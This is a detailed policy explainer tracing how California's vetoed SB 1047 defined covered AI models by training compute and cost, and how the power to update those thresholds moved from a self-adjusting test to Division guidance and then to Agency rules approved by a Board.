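# How California's SB 1047 Would Have Updated Its Compute Thresholds

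## What SB 1047 regulated and why it counted computing power

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Whether the bill covered a model depended mainly on how much computing power its developer used to train it, and the initial threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations. The drafters knew this number would become outdated, so between February and August they wrote several different mechanisms to update it.

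The harms they had in mind were extreme ones. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, described the aim as protecting the public from AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, from chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and from automated crime. The bill's term for such outcomes was "critical harm". The enrolled bill, meaning the final text that went to the governor, is reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It defines a critical harm as any of the following, where a model caused it or "materially enabled" it:

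- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

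The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded the everyday harms that most AI bills of that year addressed, such as deepfakes or biased software, unless they reached the same scale.

Before training a "covered model" (one that met the bill's definition), a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep the test records, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to get a yearly outside audit starting in 2026, submit a yearly compliance statement, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.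 The state Attorney General could sue over violations. These duties applied only to developers of covered models, so the definition's compute threshold helped determine who had to comply.

### Operations, training compute and the size of 10^26

An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The bill counted "integer or floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on whole numbers and on numbers with a fractional part, so a developer could not have avoided the count by switching number formats. The threshold was a total number of operations, usually abbreviated FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOPS, a measure of speed in operations per second.

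The AI models at issue consist largely of weights, numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those weights in many small steps by running data through the model. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually to give it a new skill or style, and it normally takes far less compute than the original training.

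10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to perform that many. The bill also regulated "computing clusters", which it defined as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at peak speed, or about five weeks at a third of that speed.

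No model known in 2024 had used that much. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), said the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold. It relied on an outside estimate from a blog post by the investment firm Factorial Funds. Wiener had given about the same figure in April, writing that the largest models so far "are believed to have used only about 10^25 FLOP". Even if either estimate was two or three times too low, every existing model would still have been below the threshold, which was aimed at the next generation of models.

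Until 2027, the enrolled bill would have covered a new model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model, and become its responsible developer, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

### Why a legislature would count compute

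The trigger measured computing power, but California lawmakers were worried about what models might be able to do. Why not write the law around dangerous abilities directly?

Timing is a large part of the answer. The first duties applied before training began, when there was no model to test. Compute is one of the few things a developer knows by then, since it has to reserve the chips and pay for them. For large language models there is also a standard rule of thumb: multiply the number of weights in use at each step by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then multiply by six. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data comes out at

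6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26,

just over the line. The estimate is rough, but a developer can make it months ahead.

Compute also has some connection to ability. Wiener argued that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, in a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). He wrote that tests of existing models had not found hazardous capabilities but had found warning signs that much larger models might have them. A model above the 10^26 threshold would be larger than any yet tested, and he thought it prudent to test such a model before releasing it. Under this argument, crossing the threshold justified testing a model for hazardous capabilities but did not show that it had them.

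Counting compute also made it easier to tell which companies the law would leave alone. The Senate committee noted that 10^26 operations were out of reach for all but a handful of organisations. Wiener told critics that the vast majority of startups, and everyone building applications on other people's models, would have no new duties. That would have been harder to promise with a trigger based on capability, because a small company might have had to run expensive tests just to learn whether the law applied to it, whereas a startup can tell from its cloud bill that it falls below a compute threshold.

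Outsiders can also partly observe how much compute a developer uses. A cloud company can meter the machine time it sells, but it has no comparable way to measure the knowledge of pathogens in a customer's unfinished model. The bill would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer using enough capacity to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to do so.

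President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10^26 operations as the threshold for its reporting requirements, and the Senate committee pointed out that SB 1047 adopted the same number. The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, for its AI Act, which suggests that neither figure marked a known boundary between safe and dangerous models.

All of this makes compute a convenient stand-in for dangerous capability, though it does not measure that capability directly. Wiener himself wrote that performance on any individual task also tends to rise with compute, "but with less predictability". Critical harms depend on individual tasks, such as finding a flaw in a power company's software or working out a step in making a weapon, so compute is least reliable for predicting the abilities that mattered most to the bill. Opponents led by the California Chamber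 of Commerce attacked the definition on roughly this ground, and Newsom later did the same.

### A fixed number and three ways to move it

Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated once it is written into law. As chips improve and computing gets cheaper, smaller firms can afford training runs that once only a few of the largest companies could, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to spare small developers. At the same time, training methods improve and developers get the same ability from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch dangerous models.

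The Assembly committee thought the threshold might need to move in either direction. It considered it possible, but not probable, that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could cause a critical harm. With better data and better-designed systems, a model trained with only 10^25 operations might one day be able to, and the threshold would then have to come down. Alternatively, models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. In five years, with models at 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 in existence, rigorously testing the smaller ones might make no sense and could overwhelm the regulator.

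The fine-tuning threshold seemed even less well supported. It was set at 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the main threshold, and the original developer remained responsible for any version of its model that someone else had altered using less computing power than that. The committee compared this threshold with evidence of how little data it takes to alter a model. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or very roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, put GPT-4's initial training at 13 trillion tokens. If those figures are roughly right, someone can noticeably change a model with less than a ten-millionth of the data used in its initial training. The committee did not propose a better threshold, but concluded that the evidence would improve and that somebody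 should be able to act on it.

There are three basic ways to let a legal number move.

A statute can define what it covers with a test whose results change with the facts, without a new decision by the state. This was easy for SB 1047's dollar amounts, which the enrolled bill raised each year with California's consumer price index. No official index of AI capability existed in 2024, so the early versions used a similar-performance test, which covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Someone would still have to apply that test, and the Senate committee asked who would determine which performance benchmarks counted.

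Under agency rulemaking, the legislature sets the purpose and the limits, and officials set the number and revise it. Developers get a definite figure they can check before training. However, the agency needs staff and expertise, the process causes delay, and the agency can change only what the statute allows.

The legislature can always change a compute threshold it has set by passing a new law, but this is slow and can fail. SB 1047 took nearly seven months to go from introduction to final passage, and then the governor vetoed it.

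Wiener and the committees first tried a test that would adjust automatically, then tried agency rules. Anything the agency could not change, including the $100 million cost condition, would have required new legislation.

### The bill's versions

The February text of SB 1047 proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, but gave it no power over the threshold. The June text included a Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division. Under the final text, the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government, would have written the rules, and the Board would have approved them. A common short account wrongly says that the Division had power over the threshold from the start and that the Board took its place in August 2024.

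BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists twelve versions in all. Set beside the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), they show the following sequence for the threshold:

- **February 7:** the introduced bill combines 10^26 operations with a similar-performance test.
- **March 20 and April 8:** Senate amendments rework the wording of both.
- **April 16:** the Division gains the task of issuing guidance on thresholds and benchmarks by July 1, 2026.
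- **April 30 and May 16:** further Senate amendments precede a 32–1 Senate vote on May 21.
- **June 5:** the definition pairs 10^26 operations with the $100 million cost condition, and the similar-performance test is gone.
- **June 20:** the Division, now under the Board, gains power to reset the compute thresholds by regulation, with the first rules due by January 1, 2027.
- **July 3:** the Division keeps that power through another round of Assembly amendments.
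- **August 19 and 22:** the Division disappears and its rule-making passes to the Agency, subject to the Board's approval. Tech Policy Press (2024) traces the removal to the deal that sent the bill to the Assembly floor on August 15.
- **September 3:** the enrolled bill keeps the August arrangement.

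## The Frontier Model Division versions, February to July 2024

The bill gave the Frontier Model Division no role in the threshold in February, but by late June it had given the division rule-making power over it. For about two weeks before the June change, the bill had neither a self-adjusting test nor a power to update the threshold, so only a new law could have lowered it.

### February: a test that needed no regulator

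The introduced bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's IT projects. It gave the Division twelve duties, including reviewing developers' yearly compliance certificates, advising the Attorney General on violations, publishing anonymised incident reports and drafting model jury instructions. None concerned the definition of a covered model. The closest were monitoring AI safety risks and advising the Legislature on request, so the Division could have told lawmakers that the threshold was out of date but had no power to change it.

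The Division had more power over developers whose models the bill already covered. A developer had to implement all "covered guidance", which included applicable guidance from the Division, unless it could rule out hazardous capabilities in its model. The Division could therefore have added detail to the duties, but it had no control over which developers had them.

The drafters meant coverage to stay current automatically. The February wording covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if it "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare leading models. Industry best practice and standard-setting organisations would have determined which benchmarks counted. Another clause covered any model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, so a single weak score would not have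 exempted it.

Suppose a company in 2028 plans a training run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the plain threshold. Suppose also that training methods have improved since 2024, so that developers now get the same performance from a quarter of the compute. The company should then expect its model to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and the bill covers it before training starts. In general, if methods have become *g* times as efficient since 2024, the similar-performance test works like a threshold of

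10^26 / *g* operations.

At *g* = 4 that is 2.5 × 10^25, and at *g* = 100 it is 10^24.

The test would have been hard to apply because it relied on comparison with a model that did not exist. A developer would have had to estimate how a hypothetical 2024 model would have scored, forecast the score of its own unbuilt model, and decide whether the two were "similar".

The comparison also stayed fixed in 2024, so as *g* grew, the effective threshold would have kept falling until the bill covered models trained on modest budgets and far behind the leading ones. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the sponsors' website, described the bill as covering models above 10^26 operations "and other models with similar capabilities", and said these would cost over $100 million to train. That was fair for 2024, but the bill did not yet contain a cost condition to keep it true.

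The similar-performance test could only add models, since anything above 10^26 operations stayed covered however ordinary it became. Developers of large but harmless models could avoid most duties by claiming a "positive safety determination", later renamed the "limited duty exemption". A model qualified if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had a determination. Each model that qualified would have made it easier to clear weaker ones. The February bill could therefore have covered more models or exempted more without a regulator choosing a number, but developers would have had to make most of the judgments themselves.

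### March and April: rewording, then guidance

The March 20 amendments changed the test to require enough training compute that one could expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the test was meant to keep dangerous models covered, since training was becoming more efficient and a plain count of operations might soon be inadequate. However, the new wording no longer mentioned industry practice or standards bodies, which left nobody to choose the benchmarks. The committee complained of "a lack of clarity", and Wiener promised to make it easier to tell which models the bill covered.

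The business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce was harsher. It wrote that there was little certainty about what the definition meant in practice, and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year, so the law would have to change again. The complaint about certainty was a good one, but the prediction of obsolescence applies better to the plain 10^26 figure than to the similar-performance test, which was meant to avoid that problem.

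The committee nevertheless approved the bill 9–0 on April 2, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The California Legislature's April 8 text then corrected a drafting error the committee had noticed. It removed "in 2024" from the plain count, where the phrase could be read as limiting the bill to models trained that year. It kept the phrase in the similar-performance test, where it set the year for comparison. The Division still had no role in the threshold.

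From April 16, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was now called, required the Division to issue guidance by July 1, 2026 on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for deciding whether a model was covered. The Division also had to issue guidance on the benchmarks for the exemption. For both, it had to consider how much compute had been used for covered models with and without hazardous capabilities, and any similar thresholds in federal law or regulations. It had to review the guidance at least every 24 months and update it where appropriate. The change looks like an answer to the Senate committee's question about who would choose the benchmarks.

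Such guidance would have helped developers apply the definition, but it could not have changed it. If the Division had advised in 2026 that models above 4 × 10^25 operations would probably meet the similar-performance test, a developer at 5 × 10^25 could still have argued in court that its model was too weak to qualify. A developer at 3 × 10^25 could not have been sure its model was exempt, because an unusually efficient model might still have met the test. A judge would presumably have given weight to the Division's number, but would have had to decide the case on the wording of the statute. A bill signed in autumn 2024 would normally have taken effect in January 2025, so developers would have had to interpret the test alone for up to eighteen months before the guidance came.

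### June 5: a fixed number with a price attached

The Senate passed the bill in May with the similar-performance test still in it, but the first Assembly amendments removed the test. Under the California Legislature's June 5 text, the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Both numbers were fixed, except that the dollar figure would be adjusted for inflation.

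Developers gained a great deal of certainty because they could estimate training compute and cost from their own plans, without predicting test scores or imagining a 2024 model that nobody had built. The cost floor also put into the bill the assurance that Wiener and the sponsors had been giving small companies. The floor excluded few models at first, since the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) estimated that July that training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million.

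With this certainty, the bill lost its ability to adjust for better training methods. If a developer in 2028 used 5 × 10^25 operations to match the performance of a 2024-style 10^26-operation model, the February text would have covered the new model, but the June 5 text would not. The Division still had to issue guidance, but the amendment reduced what it had to provide on coverage from "technical thresholds and benchmarks" to "information", and the plain number in the definition left little to interpret.

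After the amendment, a developer claiming the exemption still had to compare its model on the benchmarks "relevant under" the covered-model definition, even though that definition no longer mentioned any benchmarks.

Under the June 5 text, a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the compute used in the original training. That threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 operations for an original trained with 10^26, and 2.5 × 10^26 for one trained with 10^27. It rose with the compute used to train the original model, but it was not tied to any evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a model dangerous.

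### June 20: power to change the definition

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the power to update the thresholds. It heard the bill on June 18, and its amendments appeared in the text two days later. The committee rewrote the paragraph about guidance to require the Division instead to "issue regulations to update the definition" by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. Each update had to set compute thresholds for new models and fine-tuned ones. Until 2027 these would be 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations, respectively. If the Division missed its first deadline, these initial thresholds would stay in force until it acted.

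Unlike guidance, a regulation is legally binding. If the Division had set the main threshold at 5 × 10^25 operations, any model above that threshold and the cost floor would have been covered, whatever its expected performance. Another law firm, Orrick (2024), told its clients that the Division could raise or lower the thresholds, and that the yearly updates might extend the bill to more companies.

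The committee wanted the threshold to be adjustable up or down because it might prove too high to catch dangerous models, or so low that it caught harmless ones. Being able to raise it became more important because the committee also removed the limited duty exemption. The committee did this partly because the exemption required developers to judge their models before the models existed, and partly because it saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky. With the exemption and the similar-performance test both gone, regulations were the only remaining way to adjust coverage to new evidence without another bill.

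The committee's fine-tuning example, which set 200,000 tokens against GPT-4's reported 13 trillion, is even more striking in operations. Compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so for a model trained with 10^26 operations on 13 trillion tokens, one pass over 200,000 tokens would take about

10^26 × (2 × 10^5) / (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 operations.

The bill's fine-tuning threshold was about 20 million times higher, so the original developer would have remained responsible for versions of its model that other people had altered very heavily. The comparison does not show that such a small amount of training can make a safe model dangerous, since the change in behaviour may be only in tone or format.

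Lowering the fine-tuning threshold would have moved that responsibility to the people who altered the model. But the June and July texts applied the $100 million floor only to new models, so a much lower fine-tuning threshold could have given small companies the full duties of a developer. The committee said the bill affected only models costing over $100 million, which was true of the original model's cost but not of the fine-tuner's spending. The drafters closed this gap in August by adding a separate cost floor for fine-tuning.

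### How free the Division would have been

The California Legislature's July 3 text kept the new power and set out a standard for using it. The updated definition had to reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". It also had to apply to the models posing the greatest risk of causing or enabling critical harms. In writing the regulations the Division had to consider:

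- how much compute had gone into covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community, meaning developers who release models for anyone to use and modify.

The committee's description of the Division's discretion as "considerably constrained" seems overstated for the compute thresholds. The Division could have cited the European Union's figure of 10^25 to lower the threshold, or the federal figure of 10^26 to leave it unchanged. It could even have used the phrase "greatest risk" to justify raising the threshold if much larger models had appeared. The list of evidence the Division had to consider was also incomplete. The April text had required it to look at models found to lack hazardous capabilities, but the new list included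 only dangerous ones, even though the committee had given harmless 10^26 models as one reason for the power to adjust the thresholds. The list was also limited to covered models, although the best evidence for lowering a threshold would probably come from models below it. The Division could presumably have considered other evidence as well.

The cost floor was the firmest limit because only the Legislature could change it. The committee acknowledged that lawmakers might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

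Because the Division would now decide whom the bill regulated, the committee wanted it supervised more closely. The amendments moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency, and placed it under a new Board of Frontier Models. From January 1, 2026, the Board would have five members. The governor would appoint three, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would choose one each. The committee hoped this mix would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias". The Division would still have issued the regulations, and the text did not require the Board to vote to approve them.

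The committee had argued for the Board partly because the Division would also accredit the outside auditors who checked developers. The July 3 amendments removed this accrediting role but kept the Board. The Division had also lost much of its control over developers' duties as it gained control over which developers were covered. In February most developers of covered models had to implement its guidance, but by late June they only had to consider it.

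The Division's funding had changed little since February. The Division would charge fees, including one for each compliance certificate, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would go into a special fund, which the Division could spend only when the Legislature appropriated the money. Only developers of covered models would have had to submit certificates, and there were no known covered models in July 2024. Unless some appeared quickly, the Division would probably have needed other money to write its first regulations.

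| Text | Where the Division sat | Test for a new model | Division's role in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Department of Technology | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | None |
| March 20 and April 8 | Department of Technology | The same, with the performance test reworded | None |
| April 16 | Department of Technology | Unchanged from April 8 | Guidance on thresholds and benchmarks by July 1, 2026 |
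| June 5 | Department of Technology | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Guidance giving "information" on coverage by July 1, 2026 |
| June 20 and July 3 | Government Operations Agency, under the Board | As on June 5 until 2027, then the Division's compute figure and over $100 million | Regulations setting both compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, then yearly |

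## The final version: Agency rules approved by the Board

The July 3 text went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. The version that emerged on August 15 eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its power over the compute thresholds to the Government Operations Agency. The Board of Frontier Models, which would only have supervised the Division, would now have to approve each new rule before it took effect.

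### Why the Division was dropped

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin attributed the removal to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer whose future models the bill would probably have covered, had made a different complaint. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) called the mandate of the new state bodies "broad yet vague". The Division's staff would have defined standards for a fast-moving field without having built a frontier model. The company feared that the Division would have "very wide latitude" and might, depending on its political agenda, harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies. Anthropic wanted the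 bill to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe, and saw no need for a dedicated regulator if the state no longer judged safety plans in advance.

The letter proposed that the Agency take over the threshold but be allowed only to raise it, after public notice and comment, so that the bill would cover fewer models as evidence accumulated. The Legislature accepted the transfer but kept the power to move the threshold in either direction.

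The August amendments therefore reduced overhead more than they limited officials' discretion. California would not have set up a new office, but the officials setting the thresholds would still have had no experience training frontier models. The main new restraint on them was that the Board would have had to approve their rules.

Calvin listed three responsibilities that moved to the Agency: changing the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Attorney General took over handling most of the developers' paperwork, and several smaller duties disappeared.

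| Division's duty in the July 3 text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Regulations setting both compute thresholds | Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Guidance on preventing critical harms | Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Guidance on how to conduct audits | Binding Agency regulations, with the Board's approval |
| Receiving compliance certificates and incident reports | Attorney General |
| Publishing findings from certificates and anonymised incident reports | No equivalent, but developers had to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports |
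| Drafting model jury instructions | No equivalent, but the bill listed considerations for judging whether a developer took reasonable care |
| Advice on AI emergencies and open-source policy | No equivalent |
| Charging fees to cover its costs | No equivalent |
| Publishing the inflation-adjusted dollar amounts | No equivalent, though the amounts still rose each year |

Without fees, the Agency would have needed money from the state budget to write a new rule every year.

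The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, complained in Tech Policy Press that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". The complaint is reasonable for monitoring, since no state office would still have had to review every developer's yearly certificate. It doesn't fit the thresholds, because the Agency received the Division's power over them with the same deadline. In a second letter, to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) also noticed how much had survived, and listed the Agency's binding audit rules among its remaining concerns. Anthropic did not repeat its request for a threshold that could only rise. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

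### How a new threshold would have taken effect

The California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The July 3 text had told the Division to update "the definition" of a covered model, which a bold regulator might have read as permission to add other conditions, such as a minimum benchmark score. The final wording referred to the two thresholds, which made that reading harder to defend.

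The standard for each update was much the same as in July, except that the definition now had to apply to models posing a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harms, rather than the "greatest risk".

This change could have mattered a lot as models grew. Suppose that by 2030 ten models have used more than 10^27 operations and another fifty have used between 10^26 and 10^27, and that all sixty could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the July wording, the Division could have raised the threshold to 10^27 by arguing that the ten largest models posed the greatest risk. To do the same under the final wording, the Agency would have had to explain why the other fifty did not pose a significant risk. It could still have done so if tests had shown that those fifty were harmless.

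The Agency would have had to weigh the same three factors as the Division: the compute used for dangerous covered models, similar federal thresholds and input from stakeholders. In the first round, every covered model would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations or fine-tuned from a model that was. If the smallest dangerous one had used 5 × 10^26, that would have been some evidence for raising the threshold. But data about covered models could not have shown directly that an uncovered model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was dangerous. The Agency would have had to get that evidence from the scientific literature or from stakeholders.

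The federal factor would probably have helped less than the drafters expected. The obvious federal comparison in 2024 was the 10^26 figure in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The enrolled bill did not exempt these regulations from California's Administrative Procedure Act, so the usual rulemaking steps would have applied. The Agency would have had to publish its proposed thresholds with its reasons and an assessment of their economic impact, accept public comments for at least 45 days, and respond to them in writing. The state's Office of Administrative Law would then have had 30 working days to review the rule on grounds including legal authority, necessity and clarity. The comment period and this review alone could have taken about three months. To meet the first deadline, the Agency would probably have needed a draft by the middle of 2026,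 only months after the Board's members were due to take their seats. Because a new rule was due every year, it would have had to start on the next one almost immediately.

### The nine-member Board

The August amendments enlarged the Board from five members to nine and added expertise in the harms the bill was meant to prevent. From January 1, 2026, its members would have been:

- five people appointed by the governor and confirmed by the Senate: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
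- two academics with expertise in AI, appointed by the Speaker of the Assembly;
- two people appointed by the Senate Rules Committee, with no particular expertise required.

The Board could approve or refuse a regulation, but the bill gave it no power to write a threshold of its own. If it rejected the Agency's number, it would have to wait for another proposal.

Members could serve for at most eight consecutive years, had to be free of outside influence, and could not take instructions from anyone. But each served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, so a governor could have dismissed any of the governor's five appointees over their votes. The governor also appoints the secretary who runs the Agency. The Board's approval would have added expertise to the decision, but it would not have been much of a check on a determined governor, who could have controlled both the Agency proposing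 the rule and a majority of the Board.

The conflict-of-interest rule barred members from having a financial interest in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board". This appears to have excluded anyone with shares in a company that developed covered models, which would have made it hard to fill the industry seat from the leading developers. But a member with shares in a company whose largest model was just below the threshold would apparently have had no conflict, even when voting on whether to lower the threshold and bring that company under the law.

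### If no rule was adopted

As in the June and July texts, if the regulator missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until the regulator adopted a regulation. A delay, a shortage of money or a deadlock with the Board would therefore have left the original thresholds and the developers' duties in place.

The old thresholds applied until the Agency "adopted" a regulation, but a separate clause required the Board to approve "adopted" regulations before they took effect. Read literally, the bill could have let the old thresholds lapse while an adopted rule was still awaiting Board approval, leaving no threshold in force. A court would almost certainly have avoided that result, particularly since the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes.

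The bill had no fallback for later years, and probably didn't need one. A California regulation normally remains in force until the agency amends or repeals it, so if the Agency had missed the 2028 deadline, its 2027 thresholds would have continued to apply.

### The cost floors

The Agency could change the compute thresholds but not the cost floors of $100 million for new models and $10 million for fine-tuning. Only the Legislature could change those, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment that was to begin in 2026.

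The law would have covered a new model only if its compute exceeded both the Agency's threshold and the amount that $100 million could buy, so the Agency's threshold would have decided coverage only when it was the larger of the two.

To see how this works, take an illustrative chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second, which is the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Suppose training uses 40 percent of that capacity and the chip rents for $2 an hour. It performs

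989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour,

or about 7.1 × 10^17 operations per dollar. Training with 10^26 operations then takes 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, while $100 million buys about 7.1 × 10^25 operations.

If the Agency concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations are dangerous and lowered the threshold tenfold to that figure, the change would add only models trained with between 7.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because smaller models fall below the $100 million cost minimum. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^27, would exempt every model costing less than about $1.4 billion.

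If the rental price falls to $1 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and the law no longer covers that model, whatever the Agency does. The table shows the effective threshold at each price, ignoring inflation.

| Agency's threshold | Models covered at $2 an hour | Models covered at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Above 7.1 × 10^25 | Above 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 1.4 × 10^26 |
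| 10^27 | Above 10^27 | Above 10^27 |

On these assumptions, once the price falls below about $1.42 an hour, training a model at the original 10^26 threshold costs less than the cost floor, so lowering the compute threshold has no effect on new models.

A faster chip at the same price would have the same effect as cheaper rental, and so would simpler arithmetic. The H100's rated speed is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and the bill counted all operations alike. If a developer could train mostly in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40 percent use, 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million even at $2 an hour. Switching number formats could therefore have taken a model below the cost floor without changing its operation count.

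The yearly inflation adjustment would have made matters slightly worse. Consumer prices mostly reflect housing, food and transport, and they usually rise while the price of computing falls. At 3 percent inflation, the floor would have reached about $116 million after five years, so a developer could have bought even more compute before the law applied.

The Agency had more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, while the $10 million floor buys about 7.1 × 10^24. The Agency could have cut the threshold to roughly a quarter of its original level before the floor made further cuts ineffective. The rental price would have had to fall below about 47 cents an hour for $10 million to buy more operations than the original threshold.

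In July, Anthropic had suggested setting the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $1 billion, a company would have had to spend $100 million on fine-tuning before it became responsible for the result. The final bill instead used a flat $10 million and kept a separate compute threshold. Calvin presented the dollar figure as permanent protection for open-source developers, since no agency could lower it.

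The floor was also so high that the Agency could have done little about the very small amounts of fine-tuning that had worried the Assembly's privacy committee in June. At $2 an hour, even the lowest fine-tuning threshold that would have any effect is nearly five million times the compute needed for the committee's example of 200,000 tokens.

The drafters seem to have made a mistake when they added the $10 million figure. They put it in the definition of a new covered model, where it protected small companies, but also in the definition of a "covered model derivative", an altered version for which the original developer could still be responsible. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If somebody spent $50,000 to make a model dangerous, the result might have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative of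 the old one. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and other parts of the bill still required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

### Could the Agency have widened the law?

Critics of the updating power feared that officials would use it to bring smaller companies under the law. Legislators had set the threshold at a level that almost nobody had reached, but an agency could later have changed it without another vote by the legislature.

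The cost floors gave the bill's defenders a good reply. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already stressed that the $100 million condition was "baked into" the definition. Even if the Agency had cut the compute threshold to a single operation, a startup spending $20 million on a new model would still have had no duties as its developer. Some objections were out of date by August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted the AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open AI development, as objecting that the bill covered models of "similar performance" on undefined benchmarks, but the Assembly had removed that test on June 5.

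The same cost floors could also have prevented the Agency from covering a model, even with strong evidence that it was dangerous. In the example above, a model trained with 10^26 operations falls below the $100 million floor once the rental price drops by about 30 percent. The committee had admitted that changing the $100 million figure in that case might require new legislation.

The floors also greatly reduced the practical difference between the final bill and Anthropic's proposal for a threshold that could only rise. At $2 an hour, the power to lower the threshold mattered for new models only between 7.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. At $1 an hour, it mattered only if the Agency had first raised the threshold and later wanted to lower it again.

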